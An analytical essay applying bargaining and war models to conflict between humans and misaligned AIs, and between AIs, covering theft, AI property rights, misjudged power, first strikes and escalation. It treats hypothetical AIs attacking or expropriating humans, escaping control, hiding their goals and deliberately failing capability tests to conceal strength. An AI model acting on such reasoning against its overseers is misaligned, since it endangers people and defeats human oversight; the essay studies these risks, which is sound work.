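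**Humans can punish the AI.** Suppose theft is worth 10 to the AI, trade is worth 6, and theft followed by punishment is worth −5. The AI will trade if it expects punishment. But once the AI has taken the zinc, humans will punish it only if doing so is better for them than accepting the loss. If losing the zinc is worth −4 to them, and recovering it and punishing the AI is worth −3, they will punish the AI. If recovery and punishment are worth −5, they will let the theft go, and an AI that foresees this will steal.

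A government that expects many thefts might punish the first at a loss to deter the rest, so the condition is too strict in that respect. It is also too lenient, because it assumes that humans always catch the AI when it steals. With these payoffs, punishment deters theft only if they catch it more than about 27 per cent of the time.

**Humans can move to a rival AI.** Suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other areas. If it takes everything, it gets 10 this year but only 2 a year afterwards, because people move much of their production elsewhere. If it skims off 6 a year, people keep enough to make staying worthwhile. Its choice depends on its discount factor δ, the value it puts on a gain next year relative to the same gain now. Let S be its income in the year it takes everything, s its yearly income after that, and T its yearly income from skimming. The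 AI skims when δ(S − s) is at least S − T. Here that means 8δ ≥ 4, so δ must be at least one half.

Being able to leave for a rival AI protects people only if they can take what the first AI wants with them. They can take their labor but not a zinc mine. The first AI must also be unable to stop them from leaving, even if it is strong enough to take all the zinc. And a rival must be willing to take less from them, which won't happen if the AIs collude.

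Thompson argues that even an AI that controlled everything would usually tax people instead of taking all they have, because people who lose everything have no reason to keep producing. The economist Mancur Olson called this kind of stake in the output of one's subjects an "encompassing interest". The argument depends on the AI caring about the distant future, which Thompson expects of a digital AI because it has no natural lifespan. Training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could therefore make a powerful one more predatory.

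*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that a superintelligence could simply force people to produce what it wanted. Thompson accepts that it might enslave them, but argues that a patient owner would still provide food, healthcare and education if that raised output. People would then survive only as long as their work was worth more than their upkeep.

The weak point is the assumption that the AI's income falls after a theft. That makes sense if the AI takes finished zinc and still needs people to make more. But it could take the mine and run it with robots. Suppose this brought in 10 in the first year and 8 a year afterwards, compared with the 6 a year it could get by taxing. If seizing the mine cost nothing, no amount of patience would make the AI prefer taxes. If it cost 20 in the first year, the AI would seize the mine only if δ were above about 0.89. A more patient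 AI would then be more likely to seize the mine, because the cost comes once and the extra income continues.

Thompson answers with comparative advantage, since the AI might have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. Whether this argument holds depends again on whether keeping people alive uses up something the AI is short of.

**The AI has no long-term stake.** In the last model, the AI has one chance to take from people and no interest in what they produce later. It will steal any large stock of zinc they build up, so they produce only enough for themselves. Suppose robbing them would then be worth 1 to the AI, and ignoring them would be worth 3 because it can spend the effort elsewhere. Trade would be worth 6, but the zinc for it doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to pay in advance and wait. It does so if it values later delivery at least half as much as immediate delivery.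 People deliver because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have. Thompson adapts this model from work by the economist Peter Leeson on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

Withholding output works only for goods that don't yet exist. An AI arriving today would find cities, farms, mines and power stations, and if it had one chance to take something, it could take those. People would also have to limit production together, since any group that built up a surplus would tempt the AI to steal it. The trade also depends on the AI not taking back its payment once it has the zinc.

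Thompson concludes that an AI will take everything only if people can't punish it, people can't leave, and the AI is too impatient to protect its future income. The robot-run mine is a counterexample, because even a patient AI takes everything there.

### Contracts and property for AIs

Salib and Goldstein start from a less extreme imbalance, in which a misaligned AI has some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk by attacking. Humans can attack it by shutting it down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. Either side can also ignore the other. The AI's payoff comes first:

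| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening to punish the AI for attacking doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Thompson's punishments could deter an AI because it was free to trade if it obeyed the law.

A legal right not to be deleted may not solve the problem. Humans would still make the AI work for them, but would have to treat it well enough that obeying was better than attacking. The AI would need more than 1,000 for this, and humans would need to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to ignore the AI. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999 to the attacker, even though the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. The AI would also have little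 reason to believe a promise of good treatment, since every improvement would come at humans' expense.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack would leave nobody to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their example, each side gains 3 from every completed trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking a peaceful opponent.

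Their calculation ignores discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of trades required. This is true only for very patient agents. If each trade is worth 0.999 times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000. To reach 5,000, the factor has to be above 0.9994. An agent that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would meet that threshold if it traded every day, but not if it traded once a week. Only future profits give an agent a reason to keep the peace, so one that expects trade to dwindle has less to lose by attacking.

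Even very valuable trade only turns the game into a Stag Hunt, in which both sides may still attack, but it reduces the trust they need to hold back. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should hold back only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that humans will hold back is enough.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people less likely to fight. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that commerce can affect human conflict, but a powerful AI might be able to replace human labour cheaply, whereas neither side in these cases could cheaply replace the other's.

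Contract rights could also make an AI more dangerous, since it could spend its earnings on becoming strong enough to stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to these rights and deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They also argue that granting rights would at worst delay a conflict, because a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack anyway. This argument depends on modeling the default situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Salib and Goldstein chose partly because it is the hardest case to solve. If the default is closer to a Stag Hunt, reassurance alone might have kept the peace, and the extra power that rights bring would be a greater risk.

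Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports their proposal for a related reason. He expects misaligned AIs to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. Their owners could modify or delete them at any time, so they would have strong reason to hide their goals or try to escape. If they could own property and trade, they could pursue many goals openly. The policy would also have little downside if AIs were aligned, because they could give their earnings to the people they wanted to help. Barnett would grant these freedoms while keeping controls on AIs.

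A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* objected that an AI will look for ways around the law wherever the law draws the line. An AI allowed to own property can make more paperclips than one that isn't, but it might make even more by secretly starting a pandemic that removed people in its way. It might do this even with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. It couldn't bargain with its victims, because the plan depends on secrecy.

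Barnett replied that well-chosen laws would give most AIs no good reason to harm people. For example, an AI with roughly human abilities that wanted paperclips would risk deactivation if it stole them, and it could buy them instead. This argument is plausible for crimes that people can detect and punish, as in Thompson's first model, but it doesn't cover an AI that expects to get away with a crime. Another commenter thought that legal rights would make AIs more confident of getting paid, but noted that governments might later take those rights away.

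### Trade between two AIs

Salib and Goldstein's default game can apply to two AIs with its payoffs unchanged, but a strong agent then has different reasons to spare a weak one.

A strong AI, A, that is short of chips might leave people alone because they don't run on chips, but it might have reason to seize the chips of a weaker AI, B. If A can do more than B with each chip at every task, A gains more by running its own programs on B's chips than by buying what B makes with them. A might also be able to copy B and use its skills without its cooperation, which it couldn't do with a human worker. Comparative advantage therefore protects a weak AI less than it might protect people. B would be safer if its hardware were useful only for its own work, or if it could erase itself before A captured it.

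B might be able to move to a rival's territory more easily than people could, since it could send a copy of itself over a network. But it might have more trouble withholding its work, because if A captured B, A could retrain it to stop resisting. Contracts between the two would work only if someone could punish either of them for a breach. Human courts could do this while governments were still able to fine AIs or shut them down. If both AIs were stronger than any government, they would need another way to enforce their agreements.

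### When one side can win at almost no cost

In his work on war between AI and humanity, Goldstein applies the bargaining model only to AIs with roughly human-level power. He compares a much stronger AI fighting humanity to a person stepping on an anthill. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side's losses from fighting fall towards zero, so a model based on those losses explains little.

Without trade, B can keep at most (1 − p) + a of the pool, where p is A's chance of winning a fight and a is the share of the pool A loses by fighting. If A wins 999 fights in 1,000 and loses only 0.0001 of the pool by fighting, B can keep at most 0.0011 of it. A bargaining range still exists, but every deal in it might leave B with less than it needs to survive.

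The weaker side may not need much, though. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that valued all sunlight equally would rather leave Earth its share than accept a one-in-two-billion chance of losing everything in a fight. It would attack only if it were almost perfectly certain of winning with almost no loss of resources. But this assumes that leaving people alone carries no risk. If they might build a rival superintelligence, the AI would also have to count that danger, which could easily be greater than one in two billion.

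## Misjudging another agent's power

In every calculation so far, both agents knew A's chance of winning. In practice, each agent has to estimate that chance, and the two estimates may differ.

Suppose A thinks it would win 80 per cent of fights with B, while B thinks A would win only 50 per cent. Each would lose 0.1 of the pool's value by fighting. A expects 0.7 from a fight and refuses any smaller share of the pool. B expects 0.4, so it won't let A have more than 0.6. No division satisfies both, because their estimates of A's chance differ by 0.3 and they would lose only 0.2 in total by fighting. If the estimates differed by less than that total loss, there would still be divisions both would accept, though fewer than if the estimates matched.

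Political scientists call this mutual optimism. The historian Geoffrey Blainey popularised the idea by arguing that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. The name is slightly misleading, because an agent can expect to lose and still be too optimistic for a deal. If A thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and B thinks A has only a 5 per cent chance, A wants at least 0.2 of the pool and B will concede at most 0.15.

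The less the agents would lose by fighting, the more closely their estimates have to match for a deal to be possible. If each agent lost only 0.01, a disagreement of three percentage points would be enough to rule out a deal. This could matter for AIs, because an AI with good backups of itself might lose much less in a fight than a country does.

Fearon cites the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as a real case. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria several times, but Russia refused to make real concessions because its leaders didn't believe Japan would dare to attack.

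### Can rational agents disagree about who would win?

Fearon considered three reasons why two sides might expect different results from a war. Leaders may believe their own propaganda. Analysts with the same facts may draw different conclusions because war is complicated. Or each side may know things the other doesn't, as Japan knew how much its army had improved over the previous decade.

Fully rational agents can disagree only if they have private information. Fearon based this on the economist John Harsanyi's principle that rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities. Even private information doesn't fully explain disagreement, because a rational agent knows that its rival has private information too and should trust its own estimate less.

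Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, extended this reasoning with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Alice may think a 4 is good enough, since it beats three of Bob's possible rolls and loses to two. But if Bob thinks the same way, he plays only with a 4 or more, so her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. The same is true for Bob, so a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only sixes, which would tie and cost both players the fee, so neither ever plays. Fey and Ramsay concluded that two rational states can't go to war through mutual optimism, since each should take the other's willingness to fight as a sign that it has misjudged the odds.

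Their proof assumes that a war needs the consent of both sides. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), objected that this lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would do better by fighting. They modelled a state that can always reopen talks after its rival has decided on war. In that model neither side ever goes to war or makes concessions, because the state that likes the existing division can stall for ever. The objection seems right for AIs, since an agent that plans to break into its rival's data centre doesn't need the rival to agree.

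### The gamble on a weak opponent

Slantchev and Tarar traced the fighting to a calculated risk. Suppose A doesn't know whether B is weak or strong. A would win 80 per cent of fights with a weak B and 40 per cent with a strong one, and a fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A makes one demand, and if B refuses, they fight.

A weak B can expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a fight, so it will let A have up to 0.9. A strong B can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it will let A have up to 0.5. (Assume that B accepts when it is indifferent.) A has two sensible demands:

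| A demands | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B accepts and A gets 0.5 | B accepts and A gets 0.5 |
| 0.9 | B accepts and A gets 0.9 | B fights, which is worth 0.3 to A |

Let q be the probability A assigns to B being weak. Demanding 0.9 gives A an expected payoff of 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q, while demanding 0.5 gives it 0.5 for certain. A therefore demands 0.9 when q is above one third.

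This can end in a fight even if A makes no mistake. Suppose half of all agents in B's position are weak, and A knows it. Demanding 0.9 is then worth 0.6 to A on average, which is better than 0.5, but it leads to a fight half the time. In a fight, A can expect 0.3 and B 0.5, so both would have preferred a split of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. A couldn't have offered that split only to strong opponents, because a weak B would have taken it too.

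A gambles when q is above (a + b) / (d + a + b), where a and b are what A and B would each lose by fighting, and d is the difference between A's chances against the two types of B. With d = 0.4 and losses of 0.1 each, the threshold is one third. Doubling both losses raises it to one half, while reducing them to 0.01 each lowers it to about 5 per cent.

If A's beliefs are accurate, fights are most common just above the threshold, where almost two thirds of the opponents it challenges are strong. A also demands 0.9 when it is 90 per cent sure its rival is weak, but then it fights only one time in ten.

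Once B has refused, A knows that B is strong, and A would rather offer it half the pool than fight. But planning a second round of talks would not solve the problem, because a weak B that expected a second offer would also refuse the first, and A would learn nothing from the refusal. Slantchev and Tarar also showed that with more than two types, A may stay hopeful after a refusal. Suppose B is equally likely to win 25, 50 or 75 per cent of fights, with costs as before. If A can make only one offer, its best is to leave B 0.15 of the pool, which only the weakest type accepts. If B refuses and A unexpectedly gets another chance, its best offer is 0.4, and the strongest type still fights.

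The gamble can cause a fight even when the two estimates are close enough for a deal. If B is weak with probability 0.4, A's overall chance of winning is 0.56. A strong B knows that the true figure is 0.4. The gap of 0.16 is smaller than the total loss of 0.2 from fighting, so by their own estimates both would prefer a division of 0.48 to A and 0.52 to B over a fight. A demands 0.9 anyway, because that demand is worth 0.54 to it on average. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, concluded that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither always necessary for war nor always sufficient. Slantchev and Tarar would still call A optimistic in this example, since they apply the word to any agent confident enough to take the gamble, so the two pairs of researchers disagree partly about a definition. Bringing the estimates closer together may not be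 enough to prevent a fight.

### Would a different way of negotiating help?

A's take-it-or-leave-it demand is a harsh way to bargain. Baliga and Sjöström asked whether any bargaining procedure could guarantee peace when one side's strength is hidden, even if the agents could sign a binding treaty and would gain nothing by striking first.

With the numbers above, a treaty that carries no risk of war has to give a strong B at least 0.5. A weak B can pretend to be strong, so it has to get at least 0.5 too, which leaves A with at most 0.5. But A can attack without negotiating, which is worth 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is more than 0.5 when q is above 0.5, so no procedure can rule out war if B is probably weak. By their formula, the probability of war at q = 0.75 is at least 10 per cent however the agents negotiate.

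When q is between one third and one half, the outcome depends on the procedure. If A can issue an ultimatum, it will gamble. If a mediator instead proposes an even split and the only alternative is war, both agents accept, whichever type B is.

Uncertainty about how much harm a fight would do is easier to deal with than uncertainty about power. Suppose both agents know that A would win 60 per cent of fights, but neither knows how much a fight would harm the other. An ultimatum can still be rejected and lead to a fight, as Fearon showed. But a mediator can propose that A get 60 per cent of what is in dispute and B get 40 per cent, and each will prefer that to fighting, however small or large the harm it would suffer.

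In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two agents that agree they are evenly matched can split the pool evenly, but they may be unable to avoid a fight if they agree on which is stronger and disagree about by how much. The model therefore doesn't support Blainey's view that rivals of similar strength are the most dangerous.

### Why agents exaggerate or hide their strength

In the gamble, A can't learn how strong B is by asking. A weak B gets 0.1 if it tells the truth and 0.5 if A believes it is strong, so it will say it is strong, as a strong B would. Fearon proved more generally that if making an announcement doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, the announcement changes neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war.

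The weeks before the First World War show why a true warning can fail to convince. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was genuine, but German leaders had expected Russia to make such threats whether or not it meant to fight. Meanwhile, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how firmly Germany backed Austria because he didn't want to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests this is partly why Britain's foreign secretary saw no need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already hard for Austria and Germany to back down.

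A signal of strength is more convincing if a weak agent would be worse off for sending it. In the example, a weak B gains 0.4 by passing for strong, so A should believe only a signal that a weak B would lose more than 0.4 by sending. States mobilise troops or sign alliances to show strength in this way. The signals that best separate the strong from the weak are often those that create a real risk of war, because an agent that is ready to fight has less to fear from war.

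Agents also have reasons to look weaker than they are. A state that reveals its forces or plans may help its enemy prepare, and may lose the chance to attack by surprise. Japan's advantage in 1904 came partly from good intelligence about Russian weaknesses, and such intelligence is worth less once the enemy knows you have it.

### When the possibility of proof makes everyone disclose

So far B could only make claims. If it could prove its strength, it might not need to bluff. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can't lie about his product but can leave things out. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer should assume that whatever he withholds is very bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. The economist Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

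Suppose B's chance of winning is 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent, all equally likely, and that A gives B a share equal to its estimate of that chance. If every type stays silent, A's estimate is the average, 50 per cent. The 80 per cent type does better by proving its strength, so A infers that a silent B is one of the other three types, whose average is 40. The 60 per cent type then does better by proving its strength too, which lowers the average to 30, and the 40 per cent type does the same. Only the weakest type has no reason to speak, so A can identify it by its silence. Economists call this unraveling. A learns B's strength exactly, without anyone forcing B to disclose it, and no longer has to gamble.

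The argument works only if the stronger types gain by revealing their strength. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) points out that this often fails when the other side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A buyer who proves how much she values a product gains nothing if the seller then charges exactly that much. A strong B facing A's ultimatum is in the same position. If it proves its strength, A demands 0.5 and B keeps 0.5. If it stays silent, A may demand 0.9, and B can expect 0.5 from the fight that follows. Proof would save 0.2 of the pool, but A would take the whole saving, so B would stay silent if disclosure had even a small drawback. If the agents instead split the saving evenly, a strong B would have good reason to prove its strength, because it would get 0.6 instead of 0.5.

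Ali and colleagues list other obstacles that earlier researchers found. Disclosure may be costly, the other side may be too naive to draw conclusions from silence, or it may not know whether the silent agent has any evidence to disclose. An AI that has never tested its ability to attack a rival could stay silent without implying that it is weak.

An agent that proves its strength can also lose some of it. Suppose a strong B has a 60 per cent chance of winning because it has found a flaw in A's software. If B demonstrates the flaw, A will fix it, and B's chance might fall to 20 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström mention that rebel groups have a similar problem, because a government that learns where their money comes from can cut it off. *Conditional Recall* (2025) treats this as a general commitment problem, in which neither side can promise not to exploit what it learns. It argues that the problem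 is especially severe among AI agents because they can process and exploit information on a large scale. Agents that can inspect each other's code or question copies of each other may be able to avoid the problem.

Countries sometimes prefer to hide how well armed they are, because being unarmed invites attack and being heavily armed alarms their neighbours. A country that refuses weapons inspections may therefore deter its enemies without provoking anyone else.

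An AI can prove its strength more easily than its weakness. It can deliberately fail a hacking test it could pass, but it can't easily pass one that is beyond its ability. A high score therefore shows that an AI is at least that capable, while a low score shows very little if the AI has a reason to hide its strength. This makes it hard for a weak AI to convince a nervous rival that it is weak.

### Why an AI's power is hard to judge

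The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who published a paper on war between humanity and AIs in 2025, thinks misjudging the other side's power would be one of the main causes of such a war.

Part of his case is that developers often measure an AI by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, but nobody knows how to turn a percentage of correct answers into a probability of winning a war. He also cites work from 2023 and 2024 that found systematic flaws in how researchers design benchmarks. Better tests would fix those flaws, but they still wouldn't show how to turn a score into a probability of winning. An agent's power depends on its opponent, and a test usually measures one agent at a time. If A scores 90 on a hacking test and B scores 80, A might win 55 per cent of fights or 95 per cent. The agents don't need a perfect measurement, though. In the opening example, their estimates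 of A's chance of winning need to differ by less than 0.2, and even a rough test of the two against each other might achieve that.

AI systems are also opaque. Developers don't write an AI's plans by hand, so it is hard to know in advance how it would pursue a goal, and it may behave differently in a new environment than it did in testing. Zhang and colleagues found that caution carried over imperfectly, which partly supports that worry, but they studied a small model's attitude to risk, not its ability to fight.

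Goldstein adds that the weapons are untried. A conflict with AIs might be over access to information or control of large parts of the internet, and past wars give little idea of how that would go. Human rivals have often fought over the same territory before, but humans and AIs have no such history. They would also have very different weaknesses, since a biological weapon might do nothing to a machine. AIs may make decisions far faster than people do, which would affect the outcome in ways that are hard to predict.

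If nobody can tell who would win, both sides might settle on even odds and divide the pool accordingly. Goldstein considers this possibility and gives three reasons why their estimates would still diverge. Humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. People may be overconfident, because many assume AIs will always be obedient tools. Bluffing may work better than usual when there is so little reliable information to check it against.

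### Would two AIs judge each other better?

Several of these difficulties are smaller when both parties are AIs. Both run on chips, so they share more weaknesses, and both may decide at machine speed. People's habit of underrating machines also matters less. But there is still no record of past fights, the weapons are still untried, and test scores are still hard to convert into odds of winning.

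Two AIs may also share training data, training methods or a network architecture, so they might interpret evidence in much the same way. Two copies of one model, given the same information about a possible fight, should produce similar estimates of who would win. This is a good answer to Goldstein's point about different ways of analysing evidence. He makes a similar assumption when he proposes designing AIs to reason more like humans.

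But reasoning similarly doesn't help agents if they have different information. Two copies of a model that work for different owners may control different numbers of chips and know of different flaws in each other's defences. Each still has a reason to exaggerate or hide what it has. In the gamble, A understands perfectly how B thinks but can't infer from that whether B is strong.

Similar agents can also share a bias that drives their estimates apart. Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, are evenly matched, but training has led both to overrate their own chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Each gives itself a 65 per cent chance, so their estimates of A's chance are 0.65 and 0.35. This 0.3 gap is enough to prevent a deal when the two sides would lose a total of 0.2 by fighting.

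Similarity still seems likely to help on balance, at least between agents that have little to hide from each other. Goldstein also proposes building AIs with a wide range of architectures so that they find it harder to act together against humanity, but this variety could make them more likely to misjudge one another.

Goldstein's other remedies include better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research on how AI systems work internally, and war games that involve AIs. Two AIs could use all of these to bring their estimates closer together. Accurate measurements can also reveal unwelcome facts, for example that B is growing quickly and will soon be stronger than A. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* discusses states in the period before one of them develops superintelligence. The essay applies both of Fearon's explanations and gives more weight to the inability to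 commit than to private information.

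## Attacking first for fear of being attacked

Two agents can know each other's strength exactly and still fight if there is a first-strike advantage. For example, an AI that breaks into a rival's systems without warning may disable defences that it would otherwise have to overcome.

Suppose A wins 75 per cent of the fights it starts but only 45 per cent of those B starts, and each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. A can expect 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 from attacking, so it refuses any smaller share of the pool. B wins 55 per cent of the fights it starts, so it can expect 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from attacking and refuses anything less. These minimum shares add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole pool, so no division satisfies both.

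More generally, let f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and s its chance if B does. A will accept only a share above f − a, and B will concede any share below s + b. A peaceful division therefore exists only if f − s, the advantage of striking first, is less than a + b, the total cost of fighting. Fearon derived the same condition for states. The same arithmetic applies when two agents' estimates of the odds are too far apart, but here neither agent is mistaken.

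If A and B agreed on shares of 0.6 and 0.4 anyway, each would gain 0.05 by attacking while the other kept the peace, which makes their situation a Prisoner's Dilemma. An enforceable treaty would prevent war, but Baliga and Sjöström note that war may still be unavoidable if one side can attack before both have signed.

### When peace depends on what each side expects

With a smaller advantage, peace is possible but fragile. Let A win 65 per cent of the fights it starts, 55 per cent of those B starts, and 60 per cent if both attack at once. A needs at least 0.55 of the pool and B will concede up to 0.65, so a division of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B suits both. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

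| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.35 |
| A attacks | 0.55, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.30 |

This is a Stag Hunt. If r is the probability A assigns to B attacking, holding back is worth 0.6 − 0.15r to A and attacking is worth 0.55 − 0.05r. A therefore attacks if r is above one half, and B has the same threshold.

The larger the first-strike advantage, the less suspicion it takes. The table keeps the 0.6 to 0.4 division and the cost of 0.1 each.

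| A's chance if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Shares for A that both accept | A attacks if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | never |
| 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 80% |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 50% |
| 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | none | attacks anyway |

The division also affects the risk of attack. In the middle row, a deal that gave A only 0.56 would be slightly better for A than attacking a peaceful B, but A would attack if it put the chance of an attack by B above one in six. B would have more to lose, so it would attack only if it put the chance of an attack by A above 64 per cent. Bargaining hard for a larger share can therefore make the other side readier to attack, and the safest division is in the middle of the range.

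### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A's estimate of r depends partly on what A thinks B expects of A. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether guesses about each other's guesses could push two rational players into a war that neither wanted. The paper later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the paper's opening example, a householder and a burglar meet, both carrying guns. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot. Either man may then shoot in self-defence, even though the other would only have shot for the same reason.

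In Schelling's first model, each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by accident, and both sides know these chances. Both still do best to hold back if the chance is 20 per cent for each, but both attack if it is 80 per cent. Both also attack if only one side's chance is above 50 per cent, because the other side must then attack in self-defence and the first side, knowing this, attacks too.

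Schelling looked for a multiplier, by which each side's fear would increase the other's and turn a small danger into a large one, but he didn't find one here. Below the threshold, the danger stays at the original chance of a mistake, and above it war is certain. But a 1 per cent chance of an accidental attack at each turn adds up to more than one half after 69 turns, and in a long enough game whoever moves first will attack at once.

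In this model, an agent can also have a reason to weaken itself. If B has a 60 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, A can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from attacking and 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 from holding back. A therefore attacks, B foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0. If A were visibly unable to take B by surprise, it would gain nothing by attacking, so it would hold back and both would do better. A might even pay to improve B's alarm system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

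Each agent's fear increases the other's when it makes mistaken attacks more likely. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer attacks but gives more false warnings, and a false warning can provoke a real counterattack. If agent B looks more dangerous, agent A will make its alarm more sensitive. That makes A more likely to attack by mistake, which gives B a reason to make its own alarm more sensitive. Whether this process levels off or keeps escalating depends on how strongly each agent reacts to the other.

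Both sides would usually be safer if they agreed to make their alarms less sensitive, but it is hard to check that a rival has kept the agreement. An inspector can't tell from the equipment how much evidence the rival will demand before it acts in an emergency. AIs that counterattack automatically when they detect an intrusion would have the same problem, with very little time to correct an error. A third party could also set them off deliberately with an attack of unclear origin. Schelling credits the strategist Arthur Lee Burns with pointing out this danger.

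### How a few hostile agents can make everyone attack

Schelling's players know how dangerous their opponents are. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model from their 2004 work in which players lack this knowledge, and the multiplier appears even though they all calculate perfectly. Each agent alone knows how reluctant it is to attack. For an AI, that reluctance might be an aversion it picked up in training.

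In an illustrative example, two equally strong agents each hold half the pool, and fighting reduces each one's payoff by 0.1. Striking first raises an agent's chance of winning from 50 to 61 per cent, and letting the other strike first lowers it to 39. Attacking a peaceful rival is then worth 0.51 minus the agent's reluctance to attack, compared with 0.5 for peace. Agents with a reluctance below 0.01 therefore attack whatever they expect the other to do. If reluctance is spread evenly from 0 to 0.105, these hawks make up 9.5 per cent of agents, and the rest attack only out of fear of being attacked.

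An agent with a reluctance just above 0.01 attacks because it has nearly a one-in-ten chance of facing a hawk and loses almost nothing by attacking a peaceful rival. Once agents like this attack too, the chance of being attacked rises to 19 per cent, so slightly more reluctant agents also attack. That raises the chance to 27 per cent, and by the fifteenth step everyone attacks. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. Every agent, including the hawks, would have preferred mutual peace to mutual war.

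The chain can stop before every agent attacks. If reluctance were spread from 0 to 0.2 instead, 5 per cent of agents would be hawks and only 10 per cent would attack. Many agents in this population wouldn't attack even if they were certain their rival was about to strike. A few hawks are therefore dangerous mainly when many other agents are only slightly more reluctant to attack than the hawks are.

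Even two sides that expect to deal with each other forever may be unable to keep the peace. Baliga and Sjöström cite a 2010 result by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, who found that peace can't last if attacking meets a version of a condition called risk dominance. In a simple Stag Hunt, attacking is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for an agent that sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival will attack. In the earlier table, attacking is risk-dominant when A wins 69 per cent of the fights it starts, because A then attacks whenever it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 10 per cent.

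An agent can sometimes avoid a war caused by mutual fear if it visibly gives up the ability to attack. In the first population, the most reluctant agent loses 0.205 if it arms and ends up in a war, counting both the damage and its own aversion. If it disarms and meets a hawk, it loses 0.21. But fewer than one agent in ten is a hawk, and the others have no reason to fear an unarmed rival. If they leave it alone, its average loss from disarming is only about 0.02.

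Talk can also help, even though nothing stops an agent from lying. Suppose each side sends either a friendly or a tough message before choosing whether to attack. The most reluctant agents send the friendly message and hold back if they receive one in return. Hawks also send the friendly message, but attack anyway. Agents in between send the tough message, because they most want to know what the other side will do so that they can match it. This separates the most reluctant agents from the in-between ones, whose fear would otherwise have made them afraid too. If hawks are rare enough, the most reluctant agents can risk trusting a friendly message, though the method fails if no agent is very reluctant to attack.

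Two copies of the same AI might find it easier to avoid attacking each other out of fear, since each could judge the other's reluctance to attack from its own. This works only if each is sure that nobody has retrained the other.

### The ability to strike back

The most direct remedy is to make a first strike useless. Schelling illustrated the problem with two Old West gunfighters. Either man could kill the other with his revolver, but it wasn't certain that both would die, so the man who fired first had the advantage. If both could be sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by firing first. Nuclear strategists call the ability to retaliate effectively after an attack second-strike capability.

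In the opening example, no division was possible because A won 75 per cent of the fights it started and 45 per cent of those B started. If whichever agent strikes first loses a further 0.3 to retaliation, attacking is worth only 0.35 to A and 0.15 to B, and any share for A between 0.35 and 0.85 is better for both than attacking. Striking first still improves each agent's chance of winning by as much as before, but the losses from attacking now outweigh that advantage.

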